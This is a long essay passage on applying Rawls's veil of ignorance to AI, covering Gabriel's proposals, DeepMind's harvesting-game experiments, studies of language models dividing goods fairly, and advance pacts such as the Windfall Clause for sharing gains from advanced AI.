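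Even then, every participant would be human and know it, so the results would show only what one group of claimants is willing to accept. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* has the same limitation, because the participants who chose principles for AI assistants from behind the veil were also human. Asking today's AI systems would not obviously solve this, because their developers trained them on what humans have written about questions like these.

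## Choosing an AI system's principles from behind a veil

An AI system that serves many people has to follow some principle when it cannot help everyone. A tutoring assistant with a free hour could spend it on a struggling pupil, who would gain a little, or on a gifted one, who would gain more. Its developer can write a rule for such cases or leave them to whatever training produces, but either way some pupils do better than others. People who disagree about justice will disagree about the rule. One proposal is to choose it from behind a veil of ignorance, so that the developer does not simply impose its view.

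### Three procedures for people who disagree

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that finding the true morality and building it into machines is the wrong goal. He doubts that any existing theory contains the whole truth, and even someone who had found it could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason. Building one doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore force it on people who reasonably reject it.

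Training a system to imitate people still requires someone to decide whose behaviour it should learn from. The training method may also favour some principles over others. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Gabriel suspects that this suits theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism, better than theories of rights. If so, a developer who never considered which principles to choose could end up with something closer to Harsanyi's rule than to Rawls's.

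Gabriel compares three procedures that might be fair despite disagreement. The first looks for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people already accept for different reasons. Human rights are the obvious candidate, since some people support them because life is sacred and others because they promote welfare. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid harm and give little guidance on whom to help first. Gabriel also cites a review that found 84 AI ethics documents converging on five principles, including justice and fairness. The documents differed on what these words required, and few came from Africa or Latin America.

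The second procedure is the veil of ignorance. Gabriel expects people behind it to want AI that is safe and under human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. In the strongest version of this position, an AI system would not count as aligned with human values unless it benefited the world's worst-off people. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would choose different principles for a personal assistant than for a system that helps run public services.

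The third is social choice, which combines people's actual views by a formula or a vote. But people's preferences are often inconsistent, and a vote can't settle who should be allowed to vote. Economists since Kenneth Arrow have also proved that every rule for combining individual rankings violates some mild condition of reasonableness.

The veil gives more guidance about distribution than the consensus on human rights does, and it gives majorities less power over minorities than voting does. Its weakness is that someone has to predict what people would choose behind it, and Rawls and Harsanyi made conflicting predictions.

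### AI and the basic structure of society

Rawls's principles apply to what he calls the basic structure of society, the main institutions that assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. Because the principles do not apply directly to private life, a company might say that they do not cover its software.

Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, replies that some AI systems have become part of the basic structure. Algorithms help decide who gets bail, public housing, welfare payments and loans. He gives two reasons why this brings them under principles of justice:

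- **Background justice.** Many separate transactions, each acceptable on its own, can leave some people so poor that they must take whatever terms the rich offer. Institutions have to counteract this, and algorithms now do part of that work.
- **Effects on life chances.** These systems shape what people can do and how they encounter the power of the state. For example, a lender that labels someone a risk charges her more, which makes her more likely to default.

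Developers would then have to test these systems and explain them in ordinary language, and a company could not justify using one in a public role by its private goals alone. Citizens might gain a basic right to privacy. A hiring system would have to help offset disadvantages of birth, which requires more than ignoring race and sex. The difference principle would apply too.

*Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute that could limit this argument. Some scholars include only legally coercive institutions in the basic structure, which leaves out private corporations, while others include any institution whose effects are profound enough. On either view, a welfare office still has its duties when it buys software from a company. The argument is weaker for a general assistant that helps people write letters, but a system that allocated much of an economy's output would clearly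 meet both of Gabriel's conditions.

### The harvesting game

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Laura Weidinger, Kevin McKee, Gabriel and colleagues tested what people choose in five online studies. They recruited 2,508 UK residents and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension check.

Each participant joined a group of four players, who harvested trees in separate fields. Some fields were dense and others sparse, and participants expected a bonus for every tree in their own harvest. The participant chose whether an AI assistant should collect as many trees as possible or help the most disadvantaged players. An assistant told to maximise the harvest worked mainly in the dense fields, so the players who were already ahead gained most.

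Some participants chose before they knew which field was theirs, and the rest chose afterwards. The other three players were computer programs, though participants in four of the studies believed they were human. The last column below shows how many times higher the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were behind the veil:

| Study | People recruited | Version of the game | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
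| 1 | 239 | Described in words and charts | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of the first | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Played live on screen for a minute | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B", with charts | No significant effect |

*How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) reports that almost 75% of participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, which leaves about a quarter for maximising. It gives the share without the veil as both almost 25% and about half the first figure, which cannot both be right. If the 75% comes from the first study, the odds ratio of 9.3 fits the lower figure, because odds of three to one divided by 9.3 are about one to three, or 24%. This check is rough because the statistical model also accounts for each person's field. Participants who knew their field tended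 to choose whichever principle helped them.

### Whether people kept to their choice

After the game, the researchers gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle she would want in another round. The revealing cases are people whose first choice had helped them but would no longer do so. In the second study, they repeated their choice at these rates:

| First choice | Chose behind the veil | Chose knowing their field |
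|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Maximise the harvest | 29% | 33% |

Most people who chose from behind the veil to help the worst-off kept to that choice, while most of those who chose to maximise abandoned it once it no longer benefited them. This gives some support to Rawls's claim that people can live with a principle that favours the worst-off. With both principles combined, veil participants were significantly more likely to repeat their choice in the first three studies, but not in the last two.

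The extra round was hypothetical, however, so participants lost nothing by sticking to their earlier choice. The two groups also differed from the start. Someone who knew she had a sparse field may have chosen to help sparse fields for the money, and would then naturally change her mind when she got a dense one. The comparison therefore shows that choices made behind the veil were more stable, but not that the veil strengthened anyone's commitment.

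### Fairness, caution and politics

The researchers also asked participants to explain their choices. Raters who did not know each participant's group recorded whether the explanation mentioned fairness or equality. Participants behind the veil mentioned them significantly more often in every study except the fourth. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil. Attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%, and two measures of political orientation for 2.5% and 1.0%. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness.

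That comparison favours fairness too much. People gave their reasons after choosing, and anyone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged can easily call it fair, whereas the risk score came from general questions that did not mention the game. The fourth study also fits poorly with the fairness explanation, because the veil still changed participants' choices when they knew there were no other people to be fair to. Some may have been protecting themselves, and others may have applied a habit of fairness to computer programs. Schildberg-Hörisch's earlier experiment separated these motives better.

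The political result is more encouraging because it suggests that people on the left and right can agree behind a veil, although the game they played was about trees and had little to do with the issues that divide them.

### What two principles cannot show

Participants in the harvesting game could choose only between maximising the total and helping the worst-off. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups mostly wanted a high average with a guaranteed floor, which the game did not offer. Moore and colleagues found that people judging compromises preferred maximising the product of benefits to the Rawlsian rule of maximising the smallest benefit. In the running case, people choosing between the game's two principles could not pick equal shares per head. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing a wider range of principles.

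Maximising also looked unattractive in the game because it meant helping those who already had most. In a clinic where the sickest patients gain most from treatment, both principles would favour the same people.

The wording may also have mattered, because the effect was no longer significant when the fifth study removed the verbal descriptions. Weidinger and colleagues think that people need words to reason about morality, but the phrase "most disadvantaged" may instead have attracted sympathy. With 196 usable participants, the study doesn't show which explanation is right, and it may have missed a smaller effect. Gabriel and McKee nevertheless write that the pattern appeared in all five versions, and Dolan (2023) repeats the claim in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the "veil of ignorance"*.

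A larger limitation is that the game hid only participants' fields, although Gabriel proposed using the veil because people hold different values. Participants still knew their religion, their politics and their own idea of fairness. The results therefore show how people choose when they cannot favour their own interests, but they provide much less evidence about whether people with rival values would agree.

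People may also misjudge what those they are trying to protect want. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of AI in welfare decisions. Participants compared a slow decision by a human official with a faster one by AI that carried a 5 to 30% higher risk of wrongly rejecting a claim. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how willing recipients were to trust the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accuracy. Someone who makes the same mistake behind a veil could try to help the worst-off but choose something they do not want.

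Weidinger and Gabriel told Nautilus that their work is a proof of concept with a fairly small British sample. They also said that choosing principles for real systems requires democratically legitimate procedures.

### Asking a language model to divide things

A developer could instead ask a language model which division is fair. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, compared four models from 2024 with people who had taken part in a 2007 experiment. The task was to divide a few goods among people who valued them differently. In one of their examples, Ann (as we can call her) values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, while Bob values them at 35, 40 and 25:

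| Aim | Ann gets | Bob gets | Value to Ann | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal values | Third good | First good | 35 | 35 |
| No envy | First good | Second good | 45 | 40 |
| Maximin | First good | Second and third | 45 | 65 |
| Highest total | First and third | Second good | 80 | 40 |

The first two divisions leave a good unused. People in the original experiment often cared most about making everyone's value as equal as possible. The models rarely proposed an equal division of this kind unless it also passed the envy test, and they tolerated large inequalities. When there was also money to share, people used it to reduce inequality, but only GPT-4o of the four models did so.

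The models' answers also depended on the form of the question. When Hosseini and Khanna listed the possible divisions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the most equal one. Part of the original difference may therefore have come from the difficulty of working out a good division, which would probably be easier for newer models. Moore and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-4. It favoured proposals with the largest product even more strongly than people did, but in one set of simple cases where the same proposal had both the largest sum and the largest product, it mostly did no better than chance at choosing that proposal.

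In both studies, the models judged other people's shares from outside, so neither study put a model behind a veil. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021) reports that people's preferences behind a veil differ from their preferences as planners, and the same could be true of models.

Several models might do better together than one alone. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), language-model agents held 600 debates about scarce resources. One agent followed an ethical framework, and its objections moved a less constrained agent towards fairer proposals. But when the framework gave priority to the worst-off, neither agent produced the best allocation by that standard. Agreement between programs also lacks the value that agreement among people has, because the programs won't have to live with the result.

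### Whether a model is already behind the veil

A language model has no salary, race or childhood, so it might seem to reason from behind a veil already. Neuman (2026) develops this idea in *Justice After Identity*. Rawls sought impartiality by removing knowledge of identity, whereas a model might approach it by combining the viewpoints of a great many people, which Neuman calls a "view from everywhere".

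But a model's training text doesn't represent everyone equally. Educated and well-connected people write more of it, English is overrepresented, and descriptions of the poor often come from people who aren't poor. Developers then train the model further to give answers they approve of. Neuman points out that a model could recommend redistribution because it applies the difference principle, because it repeats progressive policy writing, or because its trainers rewarded answers that sounded fair. The answer's wording might be the same in each case.

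Having no position is also different from not knowing one's position. Rawls's parties protect everyone because they could turn out to be anyone. A model with nothing at stake has no such reason, which makes it more like an outside judge. This detachment seems fragile, because all four models in Hosseini and Khanna's study changed their answers when given the role of one of the recipients. The people in the original experiment showed no significant change.

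Neuman proposes tests that could separate impartial reasoning from imitation. Researchers could describe invented groups, such as the Orins and the Belans, and check whether a model changes its answer when the groups get familiar names. They could make a historically dominant group the poorest in a scenario and see whether the model helps it. They could compare a model's answers before and after its developer's final training. They could also vary the instructions, telling the model either that it has an equal chance of being anyone or only that it does not know who it will be. Neuman's draft does not report results from these tests.

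Researchers need to test separately for bias toward the developer's interests. A model could be even-handed between rich and poor and still favour AI companies when asked how much of AI's profits they should keep. To check, researchers could ask the same question about a mining firm with the same costs and profits, and see whether the model recommends a smaller share. Comparing models from rival AI companies would be less informative, since all those companies would gain from the same bias.

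Neuman concludes that models should only advise, because a recommendation from a model cannot make a division legitimate. That seems right even for a model that passed every test. Such a model could still help people by finding objections they missed or working out what each rule implies.

### Use by developers

In 2023, Gabriel and McKee presented the veil as a possible starting point for choosing AI principles, and did not claim that DeepMind had used it for a product. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mentions veils of ignorance alongside the golden rule as ideas that can help a model decide how to act. But the company's staff knew who they were and who employed them when they wrote the document. It is unclear whether any developer has published a constitution or specification whose principles people chose from behind a veil.

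A developer that wanted to choose principles from behind a veil would have to decide who runs the procedure. Bashir, who considers the veil impractical, objects that Gabriel largely leaves open who would run it and who would put the chosen principles into effect. The organiser decides what to hide from participants, which principles to offer and how to describe them, so a company in that role could influence the result even if every participant were impartial. An independent body could set the options instead, but the company would still control whether its system followed the chosen principles.

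## Agreeing on shares before the winners are known

A company that wants to choose its AI system's principles from behind a veil has to pretend not to know its own position, but much of the ignorance about who will gain most from advanced AI is real. Nobody can be sure which company or country will control the most capable systems, and the losers might end up with very little, so people have a selfish reason to insure one another now. They could actually buy this insurance, whereas Dworkin asked only what insurance people would have bought as equals.

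### Insurance for wealth and for power

Bostrom and colleagues argue that such insurance should appeal to most people because each further gain in wealth or power matters less to them than the last. For power, the insurance would guarantee everyone some control over their own life, perhaps through inalienable rights. A payment could not replace those rights, because whoever held all the power could stop paying.

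Bostrom and colleagues doubt that rich people could insure themselves well enough privately by owning a little of everything. Secretive start-ups do not sell shares to the public, a country may have committed itself to a single industry, and prices may move before investors can react. Shares also protect their owners only while courts enforce property rights. Bostrom and colleagues therefore want institutions to stay stable through the arrival of advanced AI, so that bargains people make beforehand still hold.

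### A pact among ten blocs

In an invented example, ten blocs of countries compete to control advanced AI. The winner takes all the resources unless the blocs have made a pact, under which the winner keeps 91% and the other nine get 1% each. Each bloc has either satiable or insatiable values. A bloc with satiable values has a welfare of 100 + 2.5 × log₁₀(share), or 0 if it gets nothing. A bloc with insatiable values has a welfare of 100 × its share.

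If p is a bloc's chance of winning, its expected welfare is:

- **Satiable, no pact:** 100 × p
- **Satiable, pact:** 99.9 × p + 95 × (1 − p)
- **Insatiable, no pact:** 100 × p
- **Insatiable, pact:** 91 × p + 1 × (1 − p)

| Chance of winning | No pact (either kind) | Pact, satiable | Pact, insatiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 95.0 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 95.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 97.4 | 46 |
| 99% | 99 | 99.8 | 90.1 |

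A satiable bloc gains from signing unless it is more than about 99.9% sure of winning. Even if all ten blocs were so overconfident that each believed it had a 60% chance of winning, each would still expect to go from 60 to 97.9 by signing.

An insatiable bloc gains by signing only if its chance of winning is below 10%. The ten chances add up to 100%, so unless they are all equal, at least one bloc has a chance above 10% and refuses. If they are all equal, no bloc gains or loses by signing, because insurance has no value to insatiable blocs.

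A strong bloc that is willing to sign can still demand better terms. Suppose a satiable bloc could set the losers' total share, to be split equally among them. On this welfare curve, its best choice would be a share equal to its own chance of losing. A bloc with a 10% chance of winning would set the losers' share at 90%, which gives all ten blocs equal shares. A bloc with a 99% chance would set it at 1%. The pact in the example, which gives away 9%, is what a bloc with a 91% chance would choose.

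### Rules for space

Douglas Ligor and Luke Matthews apply the same idea to space law in RAND's *Outer Space and the Veil of Ignorance* (2022). Nobody yet knows which countries will leave the most debris in orbit or who will first make money from asteroids. Ligor and Matthews suggest charging countries for clean-up in proportion to the debris they produce from now on. They think countries would never agree to pay for past debris, because everyone knows who produced it.

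Ligor and Matthews propose that developing countries get a share of mining profits after the miners' costs. In return, miners would get limited rights to a site, predictable costs and less risk of conflict. An agency could run this system in much the same way that the International Seabed Authority handles mining on the seabed in international waters. They think a company that has already begun digging will have too much at stake to agree to fair terms. They compare negotiating at that point to baseball teams having to decide what counts as a home run after the ball has hit the foul pole.

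Their precedent is the Outer Space Treaty, which banned contaminating places that might support life, long before anyone had evidence that such places existed beyond Earth. In 2017, NASA destroyed its Cassini probe to avoid contaminating one of Saturn's moons, where it had found a warm, salty ocean. People had made the rule before they knew whom it would affect, but NASA gave up only an ageing probe to obey it. The Moon Agreement is a closer but discouraging precedent for sharing wealth. Nobody could mine the Moon when the agreement was adopted in 1979, yet no major space power has ratified it. A country can refuse to share before it knows who will win if it thinks its own chances are good.

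### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose an agreement for companies. An AI firm would promise, before it had any serious prospect of extreme profits, to give away a large part of them for the benefit of humanity. The amount would depend on the firm's profits as a share of world output:

| Profits as a share of world output | Part of the profits in this range that the firm gives away |
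|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In *The Windfall Clause*, a longer report with the same title, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) calculate that a firm with profits equal to 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of them. That is close to what the winner gives up in the ten-bloc pact.

The promise is cheap to make because such profits are unlikely. In the 2019 example, a firm has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. O'Keefe and colleagues value this promise at about $650 million in 2019. Discounting from 2060 at their stated rate of 10% gives a figure closer to $1 billion, but either amount is small for a large technology company.

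Agreeing early also serves a legal purpose. American company directors have to act in the company's interests, and courts judge a decision by what was reasonable when the directors made it. A board can therefore promise away a fortune much more easily when the company is unlikely to earn it than when the company already has it. For example, investors valued all of Facebook at only $100 million in 2005. The stock options it gave Mark Zuckerberg later that year were reasonable pay at the time, even though they eventually earned him over $5.3 billion before tax.

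The Clause's money goes to humanity at large, so a firm that loses the race gets no special protection, as it would under mutual insurance. O'Keefe and colleagues expect firms to sign for other reasons, such as public goodwill, easier hiring and a lower risk of hostile regulation. They accept that a firm might evade its promise, and that careful drafting would solve only part of this problem.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) offers a stronger motive for agreeing in advance. In its model, firms can build AI faster by neglecting safety, and the winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that ruins every firm. The more a firm would hate to see a rival win, the more safety it sacrifices. If the winner has already promised to give away much of the prize, losing matters less, so firms have less reason to neglect safety.

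Suppose each firm thinks a rival's victory would be half as bad as a disaster, and giving the prize to good causes 40% as bad. Suppose also that the leader's advantage is small enough that it accepts a 60% chance of disaster. In the model, a pledge to give about 71% of the prize to good causes then leads the leader to eliminate that risk. On a scale from 0 for a disaster to 1 for winning safely and keeping everything, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71 and the runner-up's from 0.20 to 0.57.

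The leader in this example knows it is ahead. It puts some value on what it gives away, but each further unit of the prize it keeps is worth as much as the last. So firms with insatiable aims, which would reject the ten-bloc pact as insurance, might still sign to avoid a disaster. But a leader far enough ahead to be safe anyway has nothing to gain by signing. Bova and colleagues also assume the Clause takes effect only if every firm signs, so any one firm can block it.

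### What real uncertainty leaves out

Harsanyi imagines a chooser who has an equal chance of being anyone, but real competitors have very unequal chances of winning. Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways AI might reshuffle wealth. It could work like a lottery in which the rich hold more tickets, or like an urn from which everyone draws someone else's fortune. Only the urn resembles Harsanyi's veil, and the arrival of AI looks more like the lottery.

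By 2026, a few rich countries were already more likely to win than others because they had most of the advanced chips and models that the paper *Position* describes. A country that has to rent its chips is unlikely to build the most capable AI first. But it is still unclear which of the chip-rich countries or their companies will win. Canada's strategy for building up its own computing power suggests that smaller rich countries do not think the contest is over. Since the uncertainty is mostly about which of a few contenders will win, a pact based on self-interest would mostly protect those contenders.

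People with no chance of winning cannot offer the others insurance. If an eleventh bloc with no prospects asked to join the pact for a 1% share, purely selfish members would turn it away, even though including it would lower a satiable winner's welfare by only about 0.01 points. Some outsiders do have bargaining power, such as a government that could seize a company's data centres, but a veil is supposed to set such power aside. The girl in Azerbaijan has no such power, and her claim to compensation for the risk does not depend on having any.

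Future people and digital minds cannot sign an agreement. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Are we in an Original Position regarding the interests of our descendants* suggests how future people might still count. Someone who cares about her descendants 200 or 2,000 years from now has no idea who they will be or what place they will have in their society. If she had to choose that society's institutions, she would want them to be good for almost anyone. This protects future people only to the extent that people today care about their descendants, and that concern may not extend to digital minds at all. In the running case, digital minds are 99% of the population, yet ten blocs of humans could divide everything without them.

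Rawls's parties also stay behind the veil until they agree, but real uncertainty shrinks as leaders emerge. In the ten-bloc case, a favourite whose chance of winning rose from 50% to 99% would want to cut the share it promises the others from half of everything to 1%. The 2020 Windfall Clause report recommends discussing terms while conditions are still "calm", before some people are much richer and others resent them.

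When people agree early, they know less about what would be fair, including whether digital minds matter morally. A pact could deal with this problem by guaranteeing minimum shares now and leaving most of the remainder to be decided later. The ten-bloc pact instead promises 91% to whoever wins.

### Why a winner should honour the veil

Someone who knows her position can refuse to reason as if she did not. She is human, alive now and perhaps rich, and she sees no reason to give up resources because she might have been somebody else. She may still care about other people and be willing to help them from her own share, but deny that an imaginary choice obliges her to.

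The moral reply is that the veil is meant to test whether she could justify her share to people who ended up with less, not to serve her interests. If her only reason for keeping everything is that she won, any other winner could have given the same reason for leaving her with nothing. This reply should persuade anyone who wants to be able to justify herself to others, but it gives no reason to someone who does not care about that.

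A winner who refuses to share would have a weaker case if she had signed a real pact. An imaginary agreement doesn't bind anyone the way a promise does, but a real pact would have protected her while she could still have lost, so she would owe the others what she promised. Bostrom and colleagues add less demanding reasons for generosity. A winner may be unsure which moral view is right, or may just want not to be "a complete jerk". If her values are satiable, she could be slightly generous and give up almost nothing she cares about.

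The decision-theoretic reply tries to convince her without appealing to morality. It asks her to choose a policy for every position she might have occupied:

1. Before anyone had won, a satiable bloc with a 10% chance expected a welfare of 95.5 if all blocs would share after winning, and 10 if none would.
2. Other blocs might share only with those they predict would have shared with them.
3. A bloc therefore does best to be one that shares after winning, even when it has already won.

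Sharing after winning resembles taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists will object to both, since sharing now cannot change what the winner would have received had she lost. The argument for sharing also requires the blocs to predict one another well or to reason alike. It is weakest between generations, because there was probably never a chance that people alive today would be born in the distant future, and later people may think quite differently.

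Someone who refuses to commit to sharing now could also argue that she can wait. If the argument for sharing is sound, a superintelligent adviser acting for her will recognise that later and tell her to share. This is a reasonable point, but other people would have to trust both her future adviser and her willingness to listen to it, whereas they can read a signed pact today.

Even if the decision-theoretic reply works, it only requires her to set aside her position, so she can keep her loyalties. Someone who cares only about humans will choose the policy that is best for humans, whatever position she imagines herself in, and digital minds will get nothing from it unless they have something to trade. To include them for their own sake, she would have to imagine not knowing that she is human, and the theory of rational choice doesn't require that.
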